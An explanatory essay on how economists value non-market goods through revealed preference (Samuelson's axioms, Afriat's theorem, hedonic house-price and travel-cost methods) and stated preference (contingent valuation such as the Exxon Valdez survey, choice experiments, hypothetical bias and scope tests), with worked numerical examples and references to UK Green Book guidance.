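# Stated and revealed preference: how each measures what people value, and where each goes wrong

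## Two kinds of evidence about what people want, and Samuelson's theory of choice

Economists have two ways of finding out what people value. They can ask people, which gives stated preferences, or observe what people choose when they have to give something up, which gives revealed preferences. Governments use both to put a money value on things that have no market price, such as clean air, quiet streets or a lower risk of dying on the road. "Revealed preference" also has an older, narrower meaning, as the name of a theory of consistent choice that the American economist Paul Samuelson began in 1938. The valuation methods share the theory's name, but the theory alone does not provide a way to calculate money values.

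If a housebuilder wants to buy the land under a town park with free admission, the council can look up what the land would sell for, but not what the park is worth. The park is a non-market good, which means that people value it but nobody buys or sells it, so it has no price of its own. If the council leaves the park's benefits out of its calculations, it is in effect counting them as zero. HM Treasury's *The Green Book (2022)*, an edition of the guidance that UK officials follow when they assess public spending, gives the same warning about risks to life.

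Economists express the missing value in one of two ways. Willingness to pay (WTP) is the most a person would pay to get a good or avoid a loss. Willingness to accept (WTA) is the least a person would take as compensation for a loss or for going without a good. A resident's WTP for the park is the most they would pay each year to keep it open, and their WTA is the smallest yearly payment that would make up for losing it. The two can differ because income limits WTP but not WTA. For most goods, WTP also falls with each additional unit a person has, as a United Nations note on valuation principles explains. A walker's tenth visit in a month is worth less than the first, so multiplying the number of visits by the value of the first would overstate the park's value.

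The park's use value is what it is worth to the people who walk, play or eat their lunch there. Its passive-use value (some writers call it non-use value) is what people would pay for the park to exist even if they never used it. That may be a minor sum for a small town park, but it could be most of the total value of a remote wilderness. Visitors' behaviour gives evidence of use value, because they spend time and bus fares on the journey, and some pay more for a house near the gates. Someone who is glad the park exists but never goes provides no such evidence, so usually the only way to learn how much they value it is to ask them.

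### The Green Book's order of reliability

UK government departments must follow *The Green Book (2026)*, the current guidance on appraisal, when they develop proposals for significant public spending. Its chapter on valuation ranks sources of money values from most to least reliable. Officials start with market prices, excluding taxes and subsidies. If there is no usable market price, they use a generic price, which is a figure that broadly agreed research has established for reuse, such as the government's social cost of carbon. Revealed preference is next. Officials infer a price from behaviour, such as house prices near green space or the time and money people spend to reach a free site. The diagram of the ranking places stated preference and wellbeing valuation below revealed preference, along with a fallback in which officials estimate a central value and a range from whatever data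 exist.

In wellbeing valuation, researchers ask people how satisfied they are with their lives, on a scale from 0 to 10, and estimate how the answers vary with unemployment, volunteering or nearby green space. Officials then convert the change in life satisfaction into money by multiplying it by a standard value for one point over one year. The method is neither stated nor revealed preference, because nobody has to name a price or make a purchase.

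HM Treasury also ranked revealed preference above stated preference in the 2022 edition, where it called surveys of WTP and WTA "an established alternative method" for cases without robust revealed-preference data. In 2026 the UK government kept that condition but replaced its endorsement with a warning, given without a citation, that stated preference "can be unreliable" and that survey responses "are often biased or inconsistent". The change is mostly in tone, since an official with no good behavioural data may still commission a survey. Some of the bluntness may come from cutting, as the new text is more than 40% shorter than the old, according to HM Treasury's *New Green Book to ensure that investment in all parts of the UK given a fair hearing*.

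The 2026 edition's example of stated preference, given just before the warning, is the value of a quality-adjusted life year. This is one year in full health, or a longer time in worse health that counts as equivalent. The Department of Health and Social Care uses surveys to learn what value people place on different health outcomes. The rule allows this where behaviour gives no robust figure, and patients of a tax-funded health service seldom buy a year of health at a posted price. Although survey evidence ranks lower, an official who refused to use it would lose a basic measure of what health spending achieves.

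The government says it prefers evidence from behaviour because survey answers may not reflect people's true preferences. This assumes that choices do reflect them. Samuelson made the classic attempt to explain what choices can establish.

### Samuelson's axiom

The economists of the 1870s explained demand by utility, which they understood as a quantity of pleasure in the buyer's mind. As Hands recounts in *The Road to Rationalization*, their successors in the 1930s and 1940s stopped treating utility as a quantity or as pleasure, and kept only a ranking of options from better to worse.

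Economists had stopped claiming to know by introspection how utility behaves, but Samuelson, in a 1938 paper in *Economica*, thought they had not gone far enough. He argued that, by the same standard, they could not know the rate at which a person would swap one good for another, and the new theory depended on that rate. Its standard assumption was that the more bread people have relative to milk, the less milk they will give up for another loaf. Samuelson asked why anyone should believe this, except that it leads to plausible market demand, which the theory was supposed to explain. He complained that even the most modern analysis showed "vestigial traces of the utility concept".

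His alternative starts from purchases. If a shopper buys one bundle of goods when another was affordable, the shopper has revealed a preference for the bundle bought. The weak axiom of revealed preference is the requirement that the shopper never reveals the opposite. In symbols, let *p*·*x* stand for the cost of bundle *x* at prices *p*. Suppose the shopper buys *x* at prices *p* and a different bundle *y* at prices *q*. Then:

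if *p*·*x* ≥ *p*·*y*, then *q*·*x* > *q*·*y*.

In words: if *y* was affordable when the shopper bought *x*, then *x* must have been out of reach when the shopper bought *y*.

A small example shows how purchases can break the axiom. Bread costs £2 a loaf and milk £1 a bottle, and a shopper buys two loaves and one bottle for £5, when one loaf and two bottles would have cost £4. Later bread costs £1 and milk £2, and the shopper buys one loaf and two bottles for £5, when two loaves and one bottle would have cost £4. The shopper has chosen each bundle when the other was affordable, so no fixed ranking of the two can account for both purchases.

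Suppose the prices are the same but the shopper instead buys (1,3) when bread costs £2 and milk £1, and (3,1) when bread costs £1 and milk £2. Each bundle costs £5 on the day it is bought and would have cost £7 on the other day. The shopper could not afford either bundle when buying the other, so the two choices don't conflict, but they also don't reveal which bundle the shopper prefers.

By 1948 Samuelson was using the method to construct indifference curves, which he had doubted in 1938, from people's purchases. An indifference curve joins bundles of goods that a person ranks equally. "The individual guinea-pig, by his market behaviour, reveals his preference pattern," Samuelson wrote, provided that a consistent pattern exists. He credited Ian Little of Oxford with a proof that, for two goods and enough well-chosen observations, an economist can trace the exact equivalent of an indifference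 curve, and he supplied a second proof himself.

### What Houthakker, Afriat and Varian added

Comparing purchases two at a time can miss an inconsistency. Suppose the shopper also buys eggs, and makes these three purchases at three sets of prices, with quantities and prices in the order bread, milk, eggs:

| Prices | Cost of A (2,1,0) | Cost of B (0,2,1) | Cost of C (1,0,2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2,1,2) | £5 (purchase) | £4 | £6 |
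| (2,2,1) | £6 | £5 (purchase) | £4 |
| (1,2,2) | £4 | £6 | £5 (purchase) |

No pair of rows breaks the weak axiom. For instance, the shopper took A when B was affordable, and took B only when A was unaffordable. Yet the choices reveal a preference for A over B, B over C, and C over A. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker proposed the strong axiom, which rules out such circles of any length. Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2019), in *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*, explain that he also proved that it is the strongest test of whether a shopper's choices are consistent with maximising utility.

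Samuelson and Houthakker both assumed that the economist knows what the shopper would buy at every possible set of prices, which nobody does. In 1967 Sydney Afriat started instead from a finite list of purchases and asked when some utility function fits it. A utility function here is only a rule that gives every bundle a number, with higher numbers for better bundles. It fits if each bundle the shopper bought has a number at least as high as that of any other bundle the shopper could have afforded that day. Afriat proved that such a function exists exactly when the list contains no circle in which, at some step, the bundle bought cost more than the one passed up. In 1982 Hal Varian named this condition the generalised axiom of revealed preference and provided a fast algorithm for checking it.

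The theorem also turns the question into arithmetic. For two purchases, *x* at prices *p* and *y* at prices *q*, a utility function fits if and only if there are numbers *U*(*x*) and *U*(*y*), and positive numbers *λ* and *μ*, such that

*U*(*y*) − *U*(*x*) ≤ *λ*(*p*·*y* − *p*·*x*) and *U*(*x*) − *U*(*y*) ≤ *μ*(*q*·*x* − *q*·*y*).

The *U*s are the utilities of the bundles, and *λ* and *μ* are the extra utility from one more pound on each day. With longer lists, the same inequality must hold for every pair. For the inconsistent shopper, both brackets equal 4 − 5 = −1. Adding the two lines gives 0 ≤ −(*λ* + *μ*), which is impossible when *λ* and *μ* are positive. For the consistent shopper, both brackets equal 7 − 5 = 2, and many values of the *U*s, *λ* and *μ* satisfy both inequalities.

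That abundance is a serious limit on what purchases can show. Let *b* be loaves and *m* bottles, and take two rules for scoring the consistent shopper's bundles:

- Rule F: the smaller of 2*b* + *m* and *b* + 2*m*.
- Rule G: the smaller of 2*b* + *m* and *b* + 2*m* + 1.

Both rules fit the purchases perfectly. The bundles (1,3) and (3,1) tie at 5 points under F, but (3,1) wins 6 to 5 under G. If the extra point is moved to the other sum, (1,3) wins instead. More purchases would eliminate some rules, but more than one would always remain, because squaring all of a rule's (positive) scores gives another rule with the same ranking.

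Afriat's theorem also bears on an assumption that Samuelson questioned in 1938, that people will give up no more milk for another loaf as their bread piles up. If any utility function fits a list of purchases from ordinary budgets, apart from trivial ones in which the shopper can be fully satisfied, then so does one that is continuous, rises with every good, and is concave. Demuynck and Hjertstrand therefore class these properties as untestable. Because concavity implies Samuelson's assumption, no record of such purchases could refute the assumption without also refuting the idea that the shopper has a consistent ranking.

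Consistency can be tested, and people do fail the test. Sippel ran a controlled experiment in which subjects consumed the goods they chose, and found that they often violated the axioms. These failures are harder to interpret, because tastes may have changed between purchases, or the "shopper" may be a family. Demuynck and Hjertstrand note that the model of a household as a single chooser often fails to fit the data, and that economists responded by modelling its members as separate people who bargain. In *How Revealing is Revealed Preference?*, Blundell (2005) is more optimistic about using the theory in practice, and describes a powerful test of rationality that also gives a natural way to characterise changing tastes.

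### Beliefs, norms and the menu

Philosophers have raised a different objection, which applies even to people who pass every test. In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), Amartya Sen described a dinner guest who politely declines the last apple in a fruit bowl but would have taken one if there had been two. The guest violates the weak axiom by choosing nothing over an apple from one menu and an apple over nothing from a larger one. But this isn't a mistake, because whether taking an apple is greedy depends on what else is in the bowl. An observer who records only the fruit taken will misread the choice.

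People's beliefs can also make it hard to infer their preferences from their choices. *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* (2008) describes a person who watches a series of coin flips and accepts a lower payoff to bet that the next flip will differ from the recent ones. The gambler's fallacy, the belief that the other side is "due", is a far more plausible explanation than a taste for betting on change. But the choice fits both explanations, so an observer has to assume something about the person's beliefs to tell them apart.

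In *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, Daniel Hausman (2000) drew the strongest conclusion, that the notion of revealed preference is unclear and economists should abandon it. He thought its defenders had turned a fair demand, that economics be testable, into a ban on mentioning anything in people's heads. The difficulty is clear in game theory, where the outcome depends on the opponent's move as well as the player's. Nobody can infer from a player's move which outcome the player wanted without knowing what the player expected the opponent to do.

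The best-developed reply, Thoma's *In defence of revealed preference theory* (2020), concedes part of this. It argues that the critics have shown only that the theory needs a "limited mentalism" in its account of the options. The economist has to describe the alternatives as the chooser understands them, but can still treat preference itself as a pattern in behaviour. On this approach, "take the last apple" and "take one of two apples" are different options, so the guest never faced the same pair twice and the choices are not inconsistent.

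The reply works for the apple, but if economists may redescribe options after seeing the choices, they can make any behaviour look consistent, and the axiom then tests nothing. The descriptions need independent support, and the obvious source is what people say about their reasons. Philosophers still disagree about the theory. Hausman (2024), in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, answers Thoma and continues to treat preferences as states of mind. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, argues against the recent defences as a group and notes that the theory still has considerable influence among economists.

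For somebody valuing a park, the two camps differ less than they seem to, because both accept that an observer must know what people thought they were choosing. The UK government accepts a version of this even for market prices, which it ranks highest. It lists imperfect information among the reasons a price can mislead, and gives the example of a product that is worse for its buyers than they realise.

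### From consistency to money

The weak axiom can be used to test whether purchases at given prices are consistent, but even purchases that pass don't determine WTP. The consistent shopper, for example, has one loaf and three bottles of milk when bread costs £2 and milk £1. Under rule F, the shopper would give up one and a half bottles, worth £1.50, for a second loaf. Under rule G, the shopper would give up two bottles, worth £2. The purchases fit both rules equally well, so we can't tell from them which figure is right.

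Where prices vary a good deal, economists can narrow such ranges. Blundell reports tight bounds on what price and tax changes cost consumers. The park is a harder case because admission is always free. Taken literally, the theory implies that anyone who always enjoys another visit should never stop going, since they can always afford one more. People do stop, because a visit has costs other than admission, and an analyst must decide what those costs are before applying the theory. The bus fare is easy to count, but valuing the visitor's time requires an hourly rate, which Samuelson's axiom does not provide.

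The analyst also has to study trips to the park separately from everything else the household buys. This requires assuming weak separability, which means that the rate at which a person would trade one good in a group for another does not depend on goods outside the group. For example, a family's trade-off between the park and the swimming pool must not change when it buys a bigger television. Demuynck and Hjertstrand point out that every empirical study of consumption relies on this assumption, explicitly or implicitly. To value the park from behaviour, the analyst must also assume that visitors knew what they were getting, and must estimate the choices that weren't observed by picking one of the many formulas that fit the recorded ones. Surveys supply the missing price by stating one in the question, but the analyst then has to assume that people would do what they say if they really had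 to pay.

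## Inferring value from house prices and journeys

An analyst can value the park in pounds by looking at a market in which people already pay for it indirectly, such as housing. Hedonic pricing estimates how much extra buyers pay for a home near green space. In the UK government's example, officials examine how average house prices vary with the amount of green space in different areas, and take the correlation as the value that green space adds to a home. The correlation is only a starting point, because greener areas may also have better schools or less crime, and buyers pay for those too.

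### The price of one attribute

Sherwin Rosen set out the theory in 1974, treating a house as a bundle of attributes, such as floor area, bedrooms and nearby greenery. A buyer will look on a greener street if a little more greenery is worth more to them than it costs, and on a cheaper, less green street if it is worth less. Each buyer therefore chooses a house where the cost of a little more greenery, its implicit price, equals their WTP for it. Bishop, Kuminoff and colleagues (2020), in *Best Practices for Using Hedonic Property Value Models*, note that this requires buyers who are fully informed, can move freely and can find houses with any amount of the attribute.

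Researchers collect the sale prices of many houses, along with the houses' physical details and measures of their surroundings. They commonly drop sales in which the buyer and seller share a surname, since relatives may not charge the market price. They also drop obvious errors, such as a house with 1,800 bedrooms. They then run a regression, which finds the formula that best predicts price from the attributes.

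Suppose that a regression for an invented city gives this formula:

price = £100,000 + £1,500 × *a* + £3,000 × *g* − £25 × *g*²

Here *a* is floor area in square metres and *g* is the percentage of nearby land that is green. An 80-square-metre house costs £247,500 where *g* is 10 and £249,975 where *g* is 11, so the implicit price of one more percentage point is about £2,500. If a council added one percentage point of green land around 400 such homes, it would estimate the benefit at about £1 million.

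By the same formula, an 80-square-metre house with 30% green space costs £287,500, which is £40,000 more than the house with 10%. Anyone who bought the less green house passed up the greener one at that price, so the extra greenery is worth at most £40,000 to them. It could be worth far less, and one purchase isn't enough to tell how much less. Valuing the rise from 10% to 30% at 20 × £2,500 = £50,000 per home would therefore be a mistake. Analysts can narrow the range by observing the same household buying again when prices have changed, but Bishop and colleagues report no consensus on how best to estimate the value of large changes. A scheme that made the whole city greener would also change the supply of leafy streets, and therefore the prices in the formula.

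The OECD's *Revealed preference methods* summarises a study by Gibbons, Mourato and Resende (2014) of a million house sales in England from 1996 to 2008. They found that one more percentage point of green space in a ward (a small local electoral area) went with a 1.04% higher price, or £2,031 on the average house in 2008. This is a one-off sum within the purchase price, equivalent to about £71 a year at an annual rate of 3.5%.

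Economists apply the same reasoning to dangerous jobs. If workers accept an extra 1-in-10,000 risk of death each year for £60 more in pay (invented figures), then 10,000 of them together receive £600,000 for one expected death. Economists call that total the value of a statistical life. In an early UK study that the OECD describes, Marin and Psacharopoulos estimated it at £603,000 or £681,000 in 1975 prices, depending on how they allowed for trade unions.

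### Features missing from the data

The most persistent problem is that no data set includes everything buyers care about. If wealthy buyers move to areas with clean air and then vote for more school funding, a regression that omits school quality will count the value of the schools as part of the value of clean air. Omissions can also lead a regression to understate the value of clean air, because a busy local economy brings both smoke and jobs, and the jobs raise house prices.

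One remedy is to compare only houses in the same neighbourhood or labour market, as Gibbons and colleagues did, so that the effect of high wages in a region isn't mistaken for the value of its landscape. Another is to compare houses just on either side of a boundary, such as the edge of a school's catchment area. A third is to compare prices of the same house at different times. Beltrán-Hernández (2016) did this for 1,666 flood defences in England, using more than 12 million sales to see how prices changed after construction. Defences raised prices by 1% to 13%, depending on the risk and the type of property, but lowered the prices of flats and rural homes by 1% to 9%. The OECD suggests this is because floods don't affect flats and defences may spoil rural surroundings.

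Comparing house prices over time can introduce its own error, because the price buyers put on an attribute may change between sales. Kuminoff and Pope (2014) estimated willingness to pay for school quality in five US metropolitan areas during the housing boom of 2003–2007. Their estimate would have been 75% too low if they had assumed a constant price function, and 94% too high if they had used an ordinary regression that ignored omitted features.

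*Does air quality matter?* (Chay and Greenstone, 2005) deals with omitted features by using a natural experiment, in which an outside event changes the amenity in some places but not others. Under the US Clean Air Act of 1970, regulators imposed much stricter rules on polluters in counties where airborne particles exceeded a federal limit. Chay and Greenstone compared the change in house values between 1970 and 1980 in counties that were over the limit in 1975 with the change elsewhere. They used a county's legal status instead of its actual pollution because pollution rises and falls with the local economy. *Does the Clean Air Act Pass a Cost-Benefit Test?* (Tresch, 2008) explains the design. From 1971 to 1975, particle concentrations fell by 10 micrograms per cubic metre more in the counties over the limit than elsewhere, a difference of about 12% of the 1970 average.

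They found that a 10% fall in particles raised house values by 2% to 3.5%. Earlier studies had implied only 0.4% to 0.7%, which would have meant that people hardly cared about clean air. The stricter rules added about $2,400 to the value of a home, or some $45 billion across 19 million homes.

The study's data were weaker than its design. Bishop and colleagues note that critics faulted it for using county medians of what owners thought their homes were worth, and for assuming that one price function held across the United States for a decade. Sager and Singer's *Clean Identification?* (2023) supports the main finding with better data. Sager and Singer examined a 2005 limit on finer particles and found that the dirtiest areas were already improving faster, so a standard before-and-after comparison made the rule look three times as effective at cutting pollution as it was. In an ordinary regression,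 a 1% fall in fine particles went with a 0.5% rise in house prices. Using legal status, as Chay and Greenstone had, raised this to 0.8%, and correcting for the earlier trends raised it to 1.4%. So ordinary regressions probably understate what buyers pay for clean air, but the size of the correction depends heavily on the method.

### Who buys, what they know and where they look

Buyers also sort themselves by taste. People who mind smoke least have the most reason to buy where the air is dirty and houses are cheap. Chay and Greenstone found modest evidence that people in heavily polluted communities value cleaner air less. If so, a national average would overstate what a clean-up is worth to the people living there now. Where records allow, researchers match sales to buyers' incomes and family circumstances and estimate a separate value for each group.

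Buyers who don't know about a hazard won't demand a discount for it. Pope (2008) found no discount for homes in flood zones before North Carolina required sellers to disclose flood risk, and a price drop of about 4% afterwards. An analyst using only the earlier sales would have concluded that people didn't mind flooding. Analysts can avoid this mistake by using sales made after disclosure or by surveying buyers about what they believe, so a method based on behaviour sometimes requires a questionnaire as well.

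The method also assumes that identical houses sell for the same price throughout the market. That is plausible within one city over a few years, but less so between cities, where moving may require a new job. The OECD cites advice to err towards a narrow market, because including houses that buyers never considered biases the estimate, while leaving out some that they did consider only makes it less precise. But a narrow market may have too few sales to analyse, and it can't be used to value something that varies only between regions, such as climate. Discrimination is harder to fix, because people whom sellers or landlords exclude from an area can't show what living there is worth to them through their purchases.

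### Treating the journey as a price

Most visitors to a famous park live elsewhere and pay to get there. In the 1940s the US National Park Service asked ten experts how to measure the benefits of its parks. Earle (2025) recounts in *Valuing America's Best Idea* that most doubted anyone could put a dollar value on visitors' enjoyment, and that only the economist Harold Hotelling set out a clear way to do it. He proposed drawing zones around each park, so that everyone in a zone had roughly the same travel cost, and counting the visitors from each.

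This became the travel cost method. The cost of a trip serves as its price, and people who live further away face a higher price and make fewer trips. According to Parsons (2013), in *Travel Cost Methods*, analysts now usually record how many trips each person makes in a season and what a trip costs them, then estimate how the number of trips falls as the cost rises. From this demand curve they calculate consumer surplus, the difference between what people would pay and what they do pay. *Consumer Surplus with Apology* (2023), a history of the method's early years, reports that many economists regarded consumer surplus as an archaic theoretical construct.

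Suppose, for an invented park, that

yearly visits = 10 − 0.5 × cost in pounds.

Someone whose trips cost £8 makes 6 a year, and nobody comes if a trip costs £20. On a graph, the surplus is the triangle between those two costs:

½ × (20 − 8) × 6 = £36 a year, or £6 a trip.

The £48 this visitor spends on travel is not part of the park's value, because they could spend it on something else if the park closed.

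Earle applied a more elaborate version to 140 US national parks and estimated a surplus of about $10 billion a year from 2005 to 2019, four times the Park Service's operating budget in 2019. The estimate was $492 million a year for Gateway National Recreation Area, near New York City, and $333 million for the Grand Canyon. Gateway's figure is higher because millions of people can reach it cheaply, so these figures don't rank the parks by scenery.

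### Time, mixed trips and other parks

Estimates depend heavily on the value given to travel time. Researchers commonly value an hour at a third or a half of the visitor's wage. If everyone walked to the invented park, spending only time, switching from a third to a half would raise the cost of the £8 trip to £12 and the yearly surplus from £36 to £54, even though nobody's behaviour had changed. Day (2002), studying South African game reserves, argued for 150% of the wage because people dislike long journeys. The wage is also a poor guide for students and others who don't earn one. A better approach is to observe people choosing between time and money, as Fezzi, Bateman and Ferrini (2014) did with visitors who could take a fast toll road or a slower free one.

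Many trips have more than one purpose. A tourist who flies to Arizona to see relatives and spends an afternoon at the Grand Canyon has not paid the whole fare to see the canyon. Researchers usually drop such visits. They made up about 46% of the visits in Earle's sample, so excluding them makes the $10 billion estimate conservative. Other researchers ask visitors what share of their enjoyment came from the site. In a study of whale watching, Loomis, Yorizane and Larson kept multi-destination visitors and modelled them separately. They estimated a value of $50 per person per day, compared with $43 from the standard model, but the difference was not statistically significant. The treatment of mixed trips may therefore matter little for the value of a single day, but leaving those visitors out would understate the site's total benefits.

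The value of a park also depends on what else is nearby. Site-choice models account for this by estimating how people choose among sites that differ in quality and travel cost. They usually use a logit model, a formula for the probability of each choice. Day estimated that closing the Hluhluwe reserve would cost South African visitors about $474,000 a year, and closing neighbouring Umfolozi about $290,000. Closing both would cost about $1,006,000, well above the sum of the two, because visitors could no longer switch from one reserve to the other.

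Interviewing people at the park is cheap, but someone who comes twice as often is twice as likely to meet the interviewer, and people who never come are left out. Parsons gives a simple correction for both problems in the Poisson model, a standard model for counts such as trips. The analyst subtracts one from each person's number of trips before estimating. More complex models need more complicated corrections. Surveying the general population instead would include people who stay away, but it may take a great many calls to find enough visitors.

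### Values that leave no trace in behaviour

Hedonic pricing and the travel cost method measure use value only, so Earle's $10 billion includes no passive-use value.

Both methods also depend on conditions that people have already faced. If a lake has always been murky, there are no records of trips to it when it was clean, though trips to a cleaner lake nearby may help. At Clear Lake in Iowa, Corrigan and colleagues (2007) combined the number of trips that households had made in the past year with the number they said they would have made if the water had been better. The actual trips alone would have given a demand curve only for the lake as it was. With both sets of data, they estimated that a small improvement was worth about $140 per household per year and a large one about $350.

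## Asking people what they would pay

At Clear Lake, households said how often they would visit if the water were cleaner, and the researchers converted the trips into money. In a contingent valuation survey, an interviewer instead describes one change and asks people how much they would pay for it, or whether they would pay a given sum.

The best-known example is a survey that the State of Alaska paid for after the tanker Exxon Valdez hit a reef in Prince William Sound, Alaska, in March 1989 and spilled 11 million gallons of crude oil. Most Americans would never visit the Sound, so much of what they lost was passive-use value. A US court ruled that year that the public could claim compensation for such losses, and Alaska wanted to measure them for its case against Exxon.

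### The Exxon Valdez survey

For *Contingent Valuation and Lost Passive Use*, Carson, Mitchell and colleagues (2003) spent 18 months on the questionnaire, running focus groups and four pilot surveys. Interviewers then questioned 1,043 people across the United States in their homes, spending almost half of each 40-minute interview giving information. They showed maps and photographs, gave both the number of dead birds found and the size of each bird population, and said no bird species was in danger of extinction.

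The interviewer then described a programme to prevent a second spill like the first. For ten years, two Coast Guard ships would escort every tanker through the Sound. Oil companies and every household would pay a one-time tax towards it. The interviewer mentioned some reasons people gave for voting against it, such as having more important uses for the money, and asked how the respondent would vote if it cost their household a set sum, which the researchers assigned at random. The share voting for the programme was 67% at $10, 52% at $30, 51% at $60 and 34% at $120.

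The researchers set the price themselves because people who can name any figure may name a huge one to make a point about oil companies, without having to pay it. When respondents vote once on a fixed tax, they can do no better than answer truthfully, provided they think their vote might influence the decision and the government could make them pay.

When two designs seemed equally good, the researchers chose the one likely to give the lower value. For instance, they showed no pictures of oiled birds and counted "not sure" as a vote against. About 18% of respondents volunteered that Exxon or the oil companies should pay the whole cost, and these people were much less willing to pay. Their votes against may reflect whom they blamed more than how much they valued the Sound.

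### Turning votes into a value

A vote in favour at £20 shows only that the programme is worth at least £20 to that person. Suppose that in another survey 80% say yes at £5, 50% at £20 and 20% at £50. Then 30% of people have a WTP between £5 and £20, another 30% are between £20 and £50, and 20% would pay £50 or more. If the analyst counts everyone at the bottom of their range, and the remaining 20% at zero, the lower-bound mean is

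0.3 × £5 + 0.3 × £20 + 0.2 × £50 = £17.50.

Carson and colleagues added a follow-up question at a second price and got $53.60 per household by this method. About $22 of that came from the 9% of people who would pay at least $250. When they fitted a smooth curve to the votes instead, the median was $30. The mean was higher, at $97, because the curve also estimates how much more than $250 the keenest people would pay.

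The total depends heavily on which figure the analyst uses. In their original report, the researchers multiplied the median by the number of English-speaking households and got $2.8 billion. The lower-bound mean would have given $4.9 billion, and the mean from a more flexible curve $7.2 billion. The median is the highest tax that would win a majority, but a cost-benefit analysis requires the mean, because multiplying the mean by the number of households gives total benefits. The researchers used the median because it was lower and depended less on the shape of the curve.

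The survey's results were at least repeatable. Another organisation asked the same questions nationally two years later and got almost identical estimates. Exxon settled with the two governments for $1 billion, on top of the more than $2 billion it spent on response and restoration. The Coast Guard also introduced a prevention programme much like the one in the survey. A tanker with steering trouble later came within about 100 feet of the rocks before its escort pushed it away.

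### Choice experiments

The Alaskan vote measured the value of a single package, but a council deciding how much of a river to clean would rather know the value of each kilometre. In a choice experiment, respondents choose repeatedly between options described by the same attributes, such as the length of river cleaned and the yearly cost. Each attribute takes one of a few levels, perhaps 0, 2 or 5 km for the length cleaned, and the researchers vary the levels between questions.

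*Economic Valuation with Stated Preference Techniques* (Pearce and Özdemiroglu, 2002) is a guide for UK officials and part of HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance* (2013). Pearce and Özdemiroglu suggest that officials often start by favouring this family of methods. They argue that people may find it easier to pick the car that offers the best value than to say how much extra they would pay for faster acceleration. They recommend contingent valuation where officials need a value for the whole good.

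Analysts usually interpret the choices with a logit model. It gives each option a score, and the higher an option's score compared with the others, the more likely people are to choose it. Suppose the score is

*V* = 0.6 × kilometres cleaned − 0.03 × cost in pounds.

The probability of choosing option A over option B and doing nothing is then

*P*(A) = e^*V*(A) / (e^*V*(A) + e^*V*(B) + e^*V*(nothing)).

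| Option | River cleaned | Yearly cost | Score | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 km | £50 | 1.5 | 56% |
| B | 2 km | £10 | 0.9 | 31% |
| Nothing | 0 km | £0 | 0 | 13% |

In practice, the analyst starts from the recorded choices and finds the coefficients that make them most probable (here 0.6 per kilometre of clean river and −0.03 per pound of yearly cost). Willingness to pay for an attribute is its coefficient divided by minus the cost coefficient, so a kilometre of clean river is worth 0.6 ÷ 0.03 = £20 a year. At that price, the gain from one more kilometre cancels the cost. If people chose more erratically, both coefficients would move towards zero by the same proportion, and the value would still be £20.

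The simple logit model is known to predict badly when some options closely resemble each other. If the council added an exact copy of A to the list, the model would predict that B's share falls from 31% to 20%, even though the copy offers nothing new to people who prefer B. Analysts use more elaborate models in such cases.

### Do people pay what they say?

Both kinds of survey are open to hypothetical bias, the gap between what people say they would pay and what they pay when the money is real. *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation* (Arrow, Solow and colleagues, 1993), written for the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, describes a test of this in Montana. Duffield and Patterson asked one group whether they would give money to keep water flowing in two rivers where rare fish spawn, and invited a similar group to donate real money. Significantly more people agreed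 to give when the gift was hypothetical, but among those who agreed, the amounts were similar in both groups. Real donations are an imperfect benchmark, however, because people can leave the giving to others and still benefit.

Murphy, Allen and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, pooled 83 comparisons from 28 studies. The median ratio of stated to actual payment was 1.35, but the mean was 2.60 because a few studies found much higher ratios, including one of 25. Similarly, five studies with ratios of 1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.5 and 8 would have a median of 1.3 and a mean of 2.6. The common belief that people overstate their willingness to pay by a factor of two or three therefore fits the mean but not a typical study.

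*Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias* (Atozou, Tamini and colleagues, 2019) covers 462 comparisons from 87 studies and reports a slightly higher median (1.41) and a lower mean (2.11) than Murphy and colleagues found. Murphy and colleagues included only studies that used the same type of question for the stated and the real payments. Atozou and colleagues did not require this, and their sample also has many more studies that tried to correct the bias. For consumer goods alone, *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt, 2020) puts the average overstatement at only 21% and reports that it was greater for more valuable products.

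Murphy and colleagues also found more bias at higher values. Their simplest model predicts almost no bias when people say they would pay $10, but when they say $32.50, it predicts that the stated value is twice the actual one. Part of this pattern may arise because exaggeration itself raises the values a study reports.

To reduce this bias, researchers have told respondents beforehand that the results will influence a real decision, reminded them of their budget, or read them a "cheap talk" script warning that people tend to overstate what they would pay. Researchers have also asked respondents afterwards how certain they are, and counted doubtful yeses as noes. In the sample that Atozou and colleagues collected, the mean ratio was 1.42 with a remedy like these and 2.52 without one, and the medians were 1.08 and 1.58. These were different studies of different goods, so the remedies may not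 explain the whole difference. Atozou and colleagues also summarise a larger review by Penn and Hu, which found that cheap talk, certainty questions and making answers count towards a real decision were each associated with significantly less bias.

Choice experiments have the same problem. *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments*, by Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues, concludes that the remedies generally reduce the bias, with some variation, and recommends that every choice experiment include at least one. The certainty correction is weak because the analyst decides how sure respondents must be, and a strict cutoff can turn an overestimate into an underestimate.

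### Do people pay more for more?

A survey could have no hypothetical bias on average and still measure the wrong thing. If people say they would pay the same to save one lake as to save a hundred, they are probably not putting a value on lakes. A scope test checks for this by asking separate groups about different amounts of the same good.

After the spill, Exxon paid for a study that became the most famous scope test. In *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (1992), Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues asked 1,205 people in two Atlanta shopping malls what they would pay to cover ponds of waste oil in which migrating birds were dying. They told different groups that the covers would save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds a year. The mean WTP was $80, $78 and $88 respectively, and the median was $25 in every group. Desvousges later wrote that he had expected the survey to pass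 such a simple test.

Arrow and colleagues called the result "very striking" but reported a possible flaw in the questionnaire. It also described 2,000 birds as much less than 1% of the population and 200,000 as about 2%, so respondents may have seen the programmes as about the same. Still, the panel found it hard to see how the first 2,000 birds could be worth so much and the next 198,000 worth nothing. One explanation is that people were offering to pay for the "warm glow" of supporting a good cause, which doesn't depend on the number of birds.

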